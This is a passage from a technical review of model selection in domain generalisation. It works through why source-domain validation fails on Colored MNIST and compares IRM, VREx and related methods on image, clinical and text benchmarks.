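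ERM would have performed adequately here if the procedure had allowed it to train normally, since a model trained on both source domains reaches about 72%. But leave-one-domain-out validation scores only models trained on a single source domain. These behave quite differently, because colour becomes useless only when the two domains are combined.

This suggests that the collapse to 50% happens partly because there are so few sources. Suppose three source domains had the same correlations as the three in DomainBed. Leaving out the reversed one gives a colour model that scores 10%. Leaving out either of the others gives a training set with both signs, so the model follows shape and scores 75%. ERM's average would be about 53%, slightly better than guessing.

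Having only two sources also causes problems for methods that compare domains. When leave-one-domain-out validation holds out one of them, only one training domain remains, so VREx's penalty on differences in error between domains is zero whatever its weight. The weight is then chosen by comparing models on which the penalty had no effect. IRM's penalty doesn't vanish, but it favours a predictor that is optimal in every training domain, and with one domain a colour-based predictor can meet that condition.

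IRM's 23.1% on the reversed target is weak evidence of an improvement because its standard error is 10.7 points. Three repetitions with two results near 10% and one near 50% would give about these figures. In that case, the higher average would come from one selected model that performed at chance, not from IRM learning to use shape.

The outcome can be very different with other candidates. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that MBDG, also with leave-one-domain-out selection, averages 68.5% over the three targets. MBDG learns a transformation that turns a red 5 into a green 5, and trains the classifier under a constraint that discourages its predictions from changing with the colour. This constraint discourages the use of colour even when the network trains on a single domain. If MBDG's models use only shape, none of the three accuracies should exceed 75%,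 so an average of 68.5% means the lowest is at least 55.5%.

The constraint helps by keeping colour models off the list, not by making the procedure better at identifying a good model for the reversed target. With the +90% and +80% domains as sources, the procedure would still select a colour model if one were on the list. Source validation also benefits from a better list. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim used it to select among models trained with their 2026 method and reached 76.0% on the reversed target.

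### What the averages hide

Papers often report only the average accuracy over targets. For ERM under source validation on Colored MNIST, this average is 51.5%. It combines two targets where ERM is close to the best accuracy achievable from shape alone with the reversed target, where it is wrong nine times out of ten. A reader who saw only the average would probably think ERM had learned nothing, but the model for the reversed target has learned its source domains very well.

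An algorithm can also have the highest average without doing better when the correlation reverses. Under source validation, ARM has the highest average of the 14 algorithms, at 56.2%, but its lead comes entirely from the two easy targets.

Averaging over all seven datasets makes the failure even less visible. The reversed target is one of three in Colored MNIST, so it makes up 1/21 of the overall average. Raising ERM's accuracy on that target from 10% to 75% would add only about 3.1 points to that average.

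DomainBed's best-known conclusions come from these overall averages. No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point, and source validation did better than leave-one-domain-out validation. ERM averaged 66.6% with source validation, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.7% with the oracle.

The second conclusion depends heavily on the arithmetic above. For ERM, source validation leads leave-one-domain-out validation by 3.4 points, of which 2.1 come from Colored MNIST. All of that 2.1 comes from the two easy targets, where source validation selects a model with about 72% accuracy and leave-one-domain-out validation selects one that performs at chance. On the reversed target, both procedures score 10.0%. Over the other six datasets, source validation still leads, but only by about 1.5 points on average.

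The oracle's 2.1-point lead over source validation for ERM also comes mostly from two datasets. Colored MNIST contributes 0.9 points, and Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues, contributes 1.0. On the other five datasets, the oracle and source validation chose ERM models of similar quality on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take the oracle's lead as a sign that there is room for better selection methods, and say that beating leave-one-domain-out validation does not make source validation the right way to tune hyperparameters.

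Searching longer doesn't necessarily help. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran ERM with 100 settings instead of 20. Average accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0% with oracle selection, but went from 85.5% to 85.2% with source validation. The standard errors are around one point, so the changes are uncertain, but they are consistent with the longer search finding better models that source validation failed to pick.

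### A separate validation environment in hospital data

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) found that selecting models on a separate domain worked better than source validation, which seems to contradict DomainBed. The researchers predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using records of 30,680 patients from across the United States. They trained on three regions and tested on the South. For validation, they used 1,846 patients from hospitals whose region was missing from the database, and these patients served only to choose models.

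To create a reversal, Zhang and colleagues added an artificial feature to each record, a copy of the outcome that was flipped in some records. In the most extreme version, the flip rates in the three source regions were 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The rate was 0.5 in the validation environment, which made the feature worthless there, and 0.9 in the South.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for ERM were:

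| Average flip rate in the sources | Source validation | Separate validation environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| 0.3 | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| 0.5 | 0.865 | 0.865 |

When the spurious feature was strong, source validation chose models that did worse than guessing in the South, and selecting on the separate environment instead more than doubled the AUROC. IRM improved similarly, from 0.347 to 0.733. When the feature was weaker, selecting on the separate environment helped little, because the models that did best in the source domains relied less on the feature.

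A second experiment added noise to the patient's admission weight, and the noise was correlated with the outcome. In the worst case, ERM had an AUROC of 0.209 when selected by source validation and 0.492 when selected using the separate environment, which is a large improvement but still no better than guessing.

The main reason this worked when leave-one-domain-out validation on Colored MNIST did not is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the validation environment a correlation between those of the sources and the target. Relying on the artificial feature doesn't help a model there, so a model that does so scores lower than one that uses the real medical data. They say the better results were to be expected for this reason. In DomainBed, with the −90% domain as target, every domain that the procedure can leave out has a colour correlation of the same sign as the other source domains,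 so a model that uses the colour rule scores well on it.

The equivalent for Colored MNIST would be a validation domain where colour agrees with the label half the time. The colour rule would score 50% there and the shape rule 75%, so validation would select the shape rule without any data from the target domain. A domain with a fully reversed correlation, kept only for validation, would widen the gap between their scores.

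The other difference is that the clinical procedure scores the model the engineers will use. Each candidate trains on all three source regions and is validated on an additional environment. Leave-one-domain-out validation has to remove its test domain from the training data, and on Colored MNIST the remaining data is not enough to show that colour is unreliable.

Even with the separate environment, ERM's 0.678 was well below the roughly 0.87 it reached without the artificial feature. As on Colored MNIST, this was probably partly because few of the ten candidates in each search had learned to ignore the feature. The validation environment was also small, with only about 234 deaths, so its ranking of the candidates was noisy. The standard deviation over five repetitions was 0.087, compared with 0.048 for source validation.

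When Zhang and colleagues left the data unmodified, the advantage disappeared. ERM's AUROC in the South was 0.879 with source validation and 0.871 with the separate environment. They also trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital datasets, used a third for validation, and tested on images from Spain. ERM again scored slightly higher with source validation, at 0.862 against 0.845 when the model predicted eight diagnoses and 0.718 against 0.697 when it predicted only pneumonia. Most of these gaps are within the variation between repeated runs. Validating on a separate hospital is therefore not automatically better than validating on the sources. It helps when the spurious feature is less useful at that hospital than in the sources, and an engineer needs some knowledge of the feature or of the target to find such a hospital.

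The same study's results on Colored MNIST agree with DomainBed's. When Zhang and colleagues selected models by source validation, no method did significantly better than ERM. The specialised methods showed gains only when the researchers selected models on the target domain. They had no separate validation environment because the dataset has only three domains.

They also varied the label noise and the colour correlation one at a time. Target accuracy fell markedly once the label noise rose above 15%, and improved once colour disagreed with the label in more than 25% of source images. In the two-rule calculation, the ranking changes at the same two points.

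## Training methods that penalise unstable features, and how to tune them

An engineer who has no separate validation environment can instead try to train candidate networks that rely less on colour. Colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. ERM does not use this difference, but an invariance penalty uses it to discourage the network from relying on colour.

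### What IRM and VREx penalise

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats a network as two parts. A representation Φ turns an image into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues require w to be the best possible classifier for those features in every source domain at once. Among the pairs that meet this constraint, IRM looks for the one with the lowest total loss:

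minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in every source domain e

Rₑ is the average loss in domain e. For squared error and cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers), the constraint requires images with the same features to have the same average label in every source domain.

If Φ keeps only colour, the best log-odds for the label that colour indicates are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 in one source and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both. If Φ keeps only shape, the best log-odds are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 in both sources, and the constraint holds. Keeping both features violates the constraint, because the log-odds when the two features agree are ln 12 in one source and ln 27 in the other. A representation that discards everything also meets the constraint, but its loss is higher than with shape alone.

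Checking the constraint exactly would mean solving a new optimisation problem in each source whenever Φ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, makes a cheaper check. The network outputs one number per image, the log-odds of label 1, and w is now just a factor that multiplies all these outputs. If the network's overall confidence is right for a domain, changing w slightly from 1 does not lower the loss there, so the derivative of the loss is zero. IRMv1 adds the square of this derivative to the training loss:

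minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

VREx, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compares the losses of the domains directly. Its objective can be written as:

minimise (mean of Rₑ) + b · (variance of Rₑ)

### How strong the penalty has to be

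The colour rule has error rates of 0.20 and 0.10 in the two sources, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. The shape rule has an error rate of 0.25 in both, so its variance is zero. If R is the error rate, the VREx objective is lower for the shape rule when 0.15 + 0.0025b > 0.25, that is, when b exceeds 40.

Networks train on cross-entropy, which gives a different threshold. If each network has the right confidence for the pooled sources, one that uses only colour has a mean loss of 0.423, and one that uses only shape has a mean loss of 0.562. The colour network's loss has a variance of 0.0075 between the sources, so the shape network has the lower VREx objective once b exceeds about 19. IRMv1 has the same threshold for λ because the colour network is overconfident in one source and underconfident in the other, which gives derivatives of +0.087 and −0.087, each with a square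 of 0.0075.

These thresholds apply to a choice between two networks, but training can also settle on a mixture. Take the candidates from the earlier calculation, which follow colour on a fraction t of the images where the cues conflict. Their mean source error is 0.25 − 0.10t, and the variance is 0.0025t². The VREx objective is then lowest at t = 20/b, or at t = 1 if b is below 20:

| Penalty strength b | Conflicts on which the best candidate follows colour | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
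|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 100% | 85% | 10% |
| 40 | 50% | 80% | 42.5% |
| 100 | 20% | 77% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 75.2% | 73.7% |

A penalty of 40 is therefore enough for the shape rule to match the colour rule, but a candidate halfway between them does better than both. The penalty has to be many times stronger to get close to the shape rule.

### Source validation undoes the penalty

In the table, source accuracy never rises as b increases, and it falls steadily once b exceeds 20. An engineer who tunes b by source validation will therefore choose a value of 20 or less, which produces the colour rule. The penalty was meant to keep the network from using colour, but source validation favours a weak penalty because using colour raises source accuracy.

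Comparing settings by the value of the VREx objective doesn't help either. Its minimum is 0.15 at b = 0, 0.20 at b = 20 and 0.24 at b = 100, so the weakest penalty again looks best.

Twenty penalty weights spaced evenly on a log scale across DomainBed's search range would include about eight below 20. This helps explain why selection by source-domain validation led to IRM and VREx models that relied on colour.

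The main text of Arjovsky and colleagues' 2019 paper gives neither the value of λ used to get IRM's 66.9% target accuracy on Colored MNIST nor a rule for choosing it.

They do give a rule for their experiment on synthetic regression data, where they tuned λ on one of the three training environments. As in the small regression example earlier, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y. The environments have a noise level e of 0.2, 2 or 5, and the one with e = 5 served to tune λ. Whether this rule favours a strong penalty depends on which variable the noise affects. A one-dimensional version, with a least-squares model fitted to the other two environments, shows the difference:

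| Variable whose noise changes | Error of the least-squares model at e = 5 | Error of the model that uses only X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ | 3.2 | 1 |
| Y | 3.2 | 25 |

Tuning favours a strong penalty when the noise is in X₂, because the spurious variable is then least reliable in the tuning environment, and a weak penalty when the noise is in Y. Arjovsky and colleagues used both kinds of noise and report that IRM estimated the weights most accurately in every setup. Perhaps none of the λ values they tried gave a very weak penalty.

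The paper closes with a dialogue between two invented students. One suggests using cross-validation to lower the penalty when a model has too little capacity, which means falling back on ERM. On Colored MNIST, cross-validating on source accuracy would lead back to ERM even when the network had plenty of capacity.

### Adding domain discrepancy to the validation score

If source accuracy is the wrong criterion, one option is to include a measure of invariance in the validation score as well as in the training loss. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, propose choosing the model with the lowest value of:

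0.8 × cross-entropy + 0.2 × domain discrepancy

They measure the discrepancy with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the distributions of the network's features in different source domains. Within each hyperparameter setting, they keep only the checkpoints whose validation cross-entropy falls between the 5th and 50th percentiles.

Their argument for the score is a theorem about the trade-off between source error and the discrepancy between source and target. With the classifier on top of the representation fixed, requiring a lower source error can raise the smallest discrepancy that any representation can achieve, but never lower it.

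They tested the score on 12 algorithms with the reversed domain of Colored MNIST as the target. Accuracy rose for nine of them, but the average rose only from 10.2% to 11.4%. The best result was 15.6%, for VREx. By the earlier calculation, a model with that accuracy still follows colour on 91% of the conflicts.

A calculation suggests that the score does so little here because its MMD term leaves out the labels. About half of the digits are red in each source, however often colour agrees with the label, so a representation that keeps only colour has the same distribution in both sources and an MMD of zero. A shape representation also has an MMD of zero, so the score depends only on cross-entropy, which is lower for colour. The theorem, however, concerns the joint distribution of features and labels, which does change between sources for colour.

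Replacing MMD with the variance of the error would let the score distinguish colour from shape. However, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give b = 0.25, and the score would select the shape rule only if b were above 40. An engineer would have to choose the weight in the validation score without target data, which is the original problem. Lyu and colleagues set their weight heuristically and acknowledge that they have no automatic way to tune it.

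The percentile filter could also remove good models. If a penalty moves a network from using colour to using shape during training, the later checkpoints have higher source loss, and the filter removes the half of the checkpoints with the highest loss.

The results on photographs were mixed. On PACS, the score improved seven of the 12 algorithms, but the average over all 12 fell by 0.4 points because some algorithms lost around four points. On VLCS, which combines four photo collections, eight algorithms improved and the average rose by 0.5 points.

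### When the right penalty strength does not exist

Choosing a very large penalty strength b would solve the problem on Colored MNIST, at least in the calculation. In other cases no value of b works, because the spurious feature looks stable across the source domains.

The simplest case is a pair of sources with nearly the same colour correlation. If colour were right 84% of the time in one and 86% in the other, the variance of its error would be only 0.0001, so the shape rule would need b above 1,000 to beat the colour rule. If colour were right 85% of the time in both, the colour rule would meet the IRM constraint exactly. Small samples make this worse, because with 1,000 images from each source, the standard error of the difference between the two accuracies is 1.6 points, and a real gap of two points is hard to detect. Arjovsky and colleagues note that splitting one dataset at random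 gives no useful diversity, since both halves have the same distribution.

Penalties can also miss unstable features when the changes in several of them cancel out. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) shows that in a linear model IRM can fail when there are no more source domains than spurious features. Suppose Colored MNIST has an added border as a second spurious cue. Colour is right 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, the border is right 90% and 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A representation that counts how many of these two cues point to label 1 meets the IRM constraint without using shape. When both do, the log-odds of label 1 are ln 4 + ln 9 = ln 36 in each source, and when they disagree, either label is equally likely. The representation's accuracy is 85% in both sources, so VREx has no variance to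 penalise. If both cues were right only 10% of the time in the target, its accuracy would fall to 10%.

Another weakness of IRMv1 is that it checks only the overall scale of the outputs. Kamath and colleagues showed that its penalty can therefore be zero for a predictor that breaks the IRM constraint. In their second example, shape is wrong 10% of the time in both sources, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. With squared loss, the penalty is zero for a predictor that outputs 0.96 when both cues are +1 and 0.29 when shape is +1 and colour is -1. The correct values are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first source and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. The outputs are too high when the cues agree and too low when they conflict, and these errors cancel in the derivative used to compute the penalty.

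This predictor has source losses of 0.15 and 0.17, below the shape-only predictor's 0.18, so IRMv1 selects it even with an unlimited penalty. In the reversed target its loss is 0.38, higher than ERM's and about twice that of the shape-only predictor. Its accuracy stays at 90% because it still follows shape when the features conflict. The same algebra gives such solutions when label noise is below about 14.6%, but none at Colored MNIST's 25%.

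Even when a penalty makes features invariant across the source domains, the invariance may not extend to the target. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) measured how similar the learned features were across domains and whether a classifier could separate the classes in the target. On Colored MNIST, most algorithms achieved invariance only across the source domains.

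This is unsurprising for methods that match feature distributions, because shape and colour agree on 65% of the images in one source and 70% in the other, but on only 30% in the target. A network that uses both features can look almost invariant in the sources and change a great deal in the target. The problem was different on Camelyon-17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where Galstyan and colleagues found that making the features more invariant also made them less informative about the unseen hospitals.

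Some data also need a different kind of invariance from the one IRM enforces. Suppose a symptom occurs in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at two hospitals. If half of the patients at the first hospital are sick, a patient there with the symptom has a 90% chance of being sick. If a tenth are sick at the second, the chance is 50%. The disease affects the symptom in the same way at both hospitals, but IRM would reject the symptom because the probability of disease given the symptom differs between them.

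Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, blame this kind of mismatch for a result from October 2026 in which IRM did worse than ERM on Colored MNIST. They argue that the label causes the colour, so the features should have the same distribution in every domain once the label is known. Their own method, SaCRL, tries to work out from the data which of three invariances to enforce. The mean target accuracies and standard deviations over five random seeds were:

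| Method | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2% ± 11.3 |
| IRM | 21.3% ± 13.2 |
| VREx | 24.3% ± 12.8 |
| CIRCE | 10.3% ± 0.5 |
| SaCRL | 45.2% ± 10.0 |

The difference between ERM and IRM is 5.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.8, so it could easily be chance. The explanation is also doubtful for this dataset, because labels are equally common in all domains and shape therefore satisfies both IRM's condition and the one Behnam and Wang consider correct. CIRCE enforces the condition they consider correct, yet it did worst.

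A weak penalty is a more likely cause. The study searched weights from 0.5 to 5, and if IRM used the same range, every weight was below the threshold of 19 calculated above. SaCRL did better than the other methods, but its 45.2% accuracy is still worse than guessing, even though the researchers chose the penalty weight by target accuracy.

### Candidates that cannot follow colour

Source validation is harmless when no candidate can use the spurious feature, as with the grayscale networks in the 2019 experiment. If a grayscale network reads a fraction r of the digits correctly, its accuracy is 0.75r + 0.25(1 − r) = 0.25 + 0.5r in every domain. The network with the highest source accuracy therefore also has the highest target accuracy, apart from sampling error.

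Setting a minimum penalty strength can have a similar effect. In the calculation above, if an engineer allows only values of b from 1,000 upwards, source validation will select 1,000, which gives 73.7% target accuracy. Source validation would also rule out networks that such a strong penalty had reduced to guessing. But the engineer needs a reason to set the minimum that high, and if the penalised feature turned out to be reliable in the target, the model would be less accurate than one trained with ERM.

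Model-based augmentation, which MBDG uses to recolour digits, can also exclude models that rely on colour from the candidates. If MBDG's constraint is tight, every candidate has to rely on shape. This should make source validation safe, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* does not test that. It uses leave-one-domain-out selection on PACS and Colored MNIST, and a validation set from outside the training distribution on Camelyon-17.

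Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), the representation-transplant method of Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, does have a reported result under source validation, the 76.0% on the reversed target mentioned earlier. CRO first trains a network by ERM for 500 steps. It then freezes the features and retrains only the final linear layer, in a game between an adversary and a learner. In each round, the adversary alters the features to create a plausible target domain on which the current layer does badly. The learner then looks for a layer with the lowest worst-case loss over all the domains created so far. The game stops when the worst-case loss levels off, usually after three to six rounds for the reversed target.

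The alteration, or transplant, is a linear operation that changes only part of the feature space. It is meant to change information about hidden factors whose frequency varies between domains, and to keep information that determines the label the same way in every domain. On Colored MNIST, it should change information about colour and keep information about shape.

Source validation appears to work here because of which models were candidates. The CRO checkpoints for the reversed target had source errors of about 35% to 42%. Source validation would have chosen a network that followed colour, because its source error would be near 15%. The ERM phase is likely to produce such a network, so the 76.0% result implies that the networks from that phase either were not candidates or had not yet learned to follow colour.

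The search range also mattered, though it did not need fine tuning. In a separate test, CRO's target error stayed near 23% as the altered part of the feature space grew to 113 of the 128 dimensions, then rose to about 90% at 128, which is the error the colour rule would give. Source validation would probably have preferred the high-error settings, but the search included only 4, 8 and 16 dimensions.

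The successful models may not be invariant either, since their errors are consistent with partly using colour in reverse. For example, a model that follows shape when shape and colour conflict, but contradicts both on a sixth of the images where they agree, would have 65% accuracy in the sources and 77.5% in the target. Using colour in reverse helps when the correlation reverses, but in a new domain where colour kept its source correlation, this model would be about ten points less accurate than the shape rule.

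CRO guarantees the best worst-case performance only if the target is one of the domains that the adversary can create. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim acknowledge that nobody can check this from source data. They also say the assumptions hold only approximately on PACS, where drawing style affects how an object looks. CRO's average accuracy there was 84.6%, slightly below the 85.5% that DomainBed reports for ERM.

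## Checking whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy on real data

Colored MNIST is artificial, and its designers chose the probabilities that make source validation fail. To see whether it also fails on real data, researchers train many models and plot each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy. Source validation works if target accuracy increases with source accuracy and fails if target accuracy decreases.

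### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) presents such plots for more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. On many datasets the points lay almost exactly on a rising line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line. The line is straight only after a probit transformation of both axes, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

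R² measures how much of the variation in target accuracy the line accounts for:

| Source | Target | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a new set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-V2, a new set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
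| Camera traps, with pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, with models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lost accuracy in the target, but by a predictable amount, so their ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, different hyperparameters, shorter training and smaller training sets moved models along the line. Miller and colleagues conclude that where this pattern holds, one can choose a model for the target by picking the one with the best source accuracy. They also say that the pattern doesn't hold for every shift.

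A high R² is less reassuring when choosing among the five best candidates. The CIFAR-10 plots include models trained on as little as 1% of the data, which have low accuracy on both source and target data. Much of the fit comes from the difference between weak and strong models, so the strongest models could still rank differently on target data than on source data.

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) covered more kinds of shift in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned pretrained image networks of nine architectures, producing more than 31,000 models, and compared accuracies on 172 source-target pairs drawn from 36 datasets. Plotting target accuracy against source accuracy gave a clear rising line for only some pairs. For others, models with nearly the same source accuracy had very different target accuracies, every model failed on the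 target, or the points showed no clear pattern. No pair gave a falling line, so they still recommend maximising source accuracy.

They also found that source accuracy predicted target accuracy better than any other measure taken on the source data, including calibration and resistance to adversarial attacks. Accuracy on artificially corrupted source images added little, so blurring or adding noise to the validation set is a poor substitute for data from another domain. Accuracy on other domains not used in training was the best predictor.

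### Why a random shift preserves the ranking

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the line appears. The inputs for the two classes follow normal distributions centred on μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. In the target, the centre μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. For a linear classifier chosen before anyone draws Δ, they prove that

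probit(target accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × probit(source accuracy)

The error in this approximation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to the one the classifier relies on. Moving the centres along the random direction therefore hardly affects the predictions. The factor α/γ is positive and the same for every classifier, so it doesn't change their ranking.

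The argument fails when a correlation reverses because the reversal flips a part of μ that the classifiers rely on. Suppose the inputs have two independent features. One gives 75% accuracy in both domains. The other gives 85% in the source, but its correlation with the label reverses in the target. The best linear classifier for the source uses both features and is 89.2% accurate there but only 30.8% accurate in the target. A classifier that uses only the first feature stays at 75%. How well source accuracy predicts target accuracy therefore depends on whether the shift affects features that the models use.

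### Falling accuracy in tissue images

Miller and colleagues had already found that Camelyon17, the collection of tissue images from several hospitals, was an exception to the pattern that source accuracy predicts target accuracy. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. Models with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at a hospital they had not seen, and averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

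Teney and colleagues took ten networks that this dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, and froze everything except the last layer. They retrained that layer by ERM from ten random starting points, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 classifiers, which they plotted separately for each network. In nearly every plot, classifiers trained for more epochs tended to have higher source accuracy and lower accuracy at the unseen hospital.

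To cover a wider range, they also trained classifiers in sets of 24 with a loss that rewards variety:

loss = classification loss + 10 × similarity

The similarity term compares the gradients of the classifiers' outputs with respect to the network's features. Two classifiers that respond to the same features have similar gradients, so the penalty pushes them to use different features. Training with this penalty produced another 24,000 classifiers and made the pattern much easier to see. Target accuracy rose with source accuracy up to a point and then fell.

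It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the ERM classifiers from any one network differ very little in source accuracy. The slope is visible only in enlarged plots, and an engineer with a small validation set would choose between the epochs almost at random. The 1,000 classifiers also come from only ten networks, so they are far from 1,000 independent observations. The deliberately varied classifiers cover a wider range, but Teney and colleagues chose the settings to produce that range, and few engineers would train such models without a reason.

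The ten networks had similar source accuracies but different target accuracies, so source accuracy does little to help choose between them. It also ranks candidates wrongly when used to decide when to stop training one of the networks. Both problems can therefore occur in the same dataset. The trade-off between source and target accuracy is not a fixed limit for Camelyon17, since methods that use additional knowledge about the task have exceeded the best source and target accuracies in these experiments.

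### How filtering hides a falling line

Teney and colleagues then replotted their results, keeping only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotting all ten networks together. The downward slope disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like those in the earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues. Fixing the number of epochs had removed the variation that produced the slope, and the differences between networks hid what was left.

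Discarding models with low source accuracy has a similar effect. On the Colored MNIST trade-off line, keeping only candidates within one point of the colour rule's source accuracy would remove every candidate with a target accuracy above 16.5%. Teney and colleagues criticise the creators of the Spawrious image benchmark on these grounds. They tuned every method for source accuracy, which brought all the methods to 98% or 99%, and then reported no correlation between source and target accuracy. Source accuracy varied so little after tuning that a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

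This criticism applies to Wenzel and colleagues only in part. They narrowed their search in advance to four combinations of learning rate and training length, which included the best performers for each architecture. But they also trained some networks on only ten images per class, so their plots include plenty of models with low source accuracy. Such networks are probably weak in every domain. Including them makes target accuracy rise with source accuracy across the plot, but gives little evidence about whether the strongest models rely on a feature that will fail in the target domain. Testing that requires comparing similarly capable models that use different features.

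### Five more datasets

For five other datasets, Teney and colleagues used ordinary training methods, without the penalty for similarity. They repeated each experiment with ten seeds and plotted the accuracy after every epoch:

| Dataset | Task | Difference in the target | Relation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Sort paper abstracts into 172 categories | Another time period | Clear trade-off |
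| Waterbirds | Tell two types of bird apart | Reversed link between bird and background | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Scored on the worst group | Trade-off with fine-tuned networks, almost none with frozen ones |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Another time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the top |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Another time period | Mostly positive |

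The inverse pattern appeared to some extent in four of the five datasets. Teney and colleagues chose the datasets without knowing what they would find, but they took them from research on distribution shift, where difficult shifts are probably overrepresented. They say it is hard to estimate how common the pattern is.

Two of the four, Waterbirds and CivilComments, also need a qualification because their target measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over groups defined by both label and spurious feature. Average accuracy depends mostly on the large groups, where the spurious feature usually predicts the correct label, while the worst group is usually one where it predicts the wrong label. A trade-off between these two measures is therefore less surprising than one between two averages.

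Yearbook is the mildest case, but perhaps the most useful one for an engineer. Source and target accuracy rise together across all the models, so a fitted line would look reassuring. But there is a small trade-off between the two among the most accurate models, the ones an engineer would choose between.

### A feature can do harm without reversing

These plots don't show which feature is responsible for a trade-off, or whether its correlation with the label has reversed or only become less reliable. Teney and colleagues prove a theorem about the second case for linear regression, where the spurious features equal the label plus noise and the amount of noise differs between source and target. Adding another spurious feature to a model fitted on the source lowers its source error, but raises its target error if that feature's noise level changes enough. The formula in the main text has a sign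 error and uses coefficients refitted to the target, which would prevent the extra feature from raising the target error. The derivation in the appendix keeps the coefficients fitted on the source.

In the regression example from the beginning, X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1, and adding it to a model that uses only X₁ lowers the source error from 10 to about 0.9. Now let that noise have variance v in the target. The error of the model that uses both variables becomes:

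(10 + 100v) / 121

This exceeds 10 once v is above 12, and at v = 20 it is 16.6, although X₂ is still positively correlated with Y. In this example, only an increase in noise can do harm, because a decrease improves the model that uses both variables.

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's target error when the labels are noisy.

### Text classifiers with reversed shortcuts

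A direct comparison of ERM and IRM comes from Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They trained text classifiers on three tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. For each task they created a shortcut in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text, chosen to match the label most of the time.
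- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word.
- **Selection bias:** they inserted nothing, but kept mostly texts in which an existing feature matched the label. The feature was the star rating for book reviews and the length of the text for the other two tasks.

Each shortcut was more reliable in one source domain than in the other, and pointed the wrong way in the target. Every model used the same frozen language network with one trainable layer on top, so ERM and IRM differed only in their training objective. The results, averaged over three seeds, were:

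| Shortcut | Task | ERM, source | IRM, source | ERM, target | IRM, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | Book reviews | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label-generated | News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label-generated | Film plots | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Book reviews | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding | News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
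| Confounding | Film plots | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection bias | Book reviews | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection bias | News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection bias | Film plots | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

ERM has higher source accuracy than IRM in all nine rows, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but its target accuracy is lower in every row, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. An engineer who chose between them by source validation would pick the wrong method every time. The size of ERM's source lead also doesn't predict how far it falls behind in the target. In two of the film-plot rows, ERM leads by 2.2 points in the source, but it trails by 58.1 points in the target in one row and 6.9 in the other.

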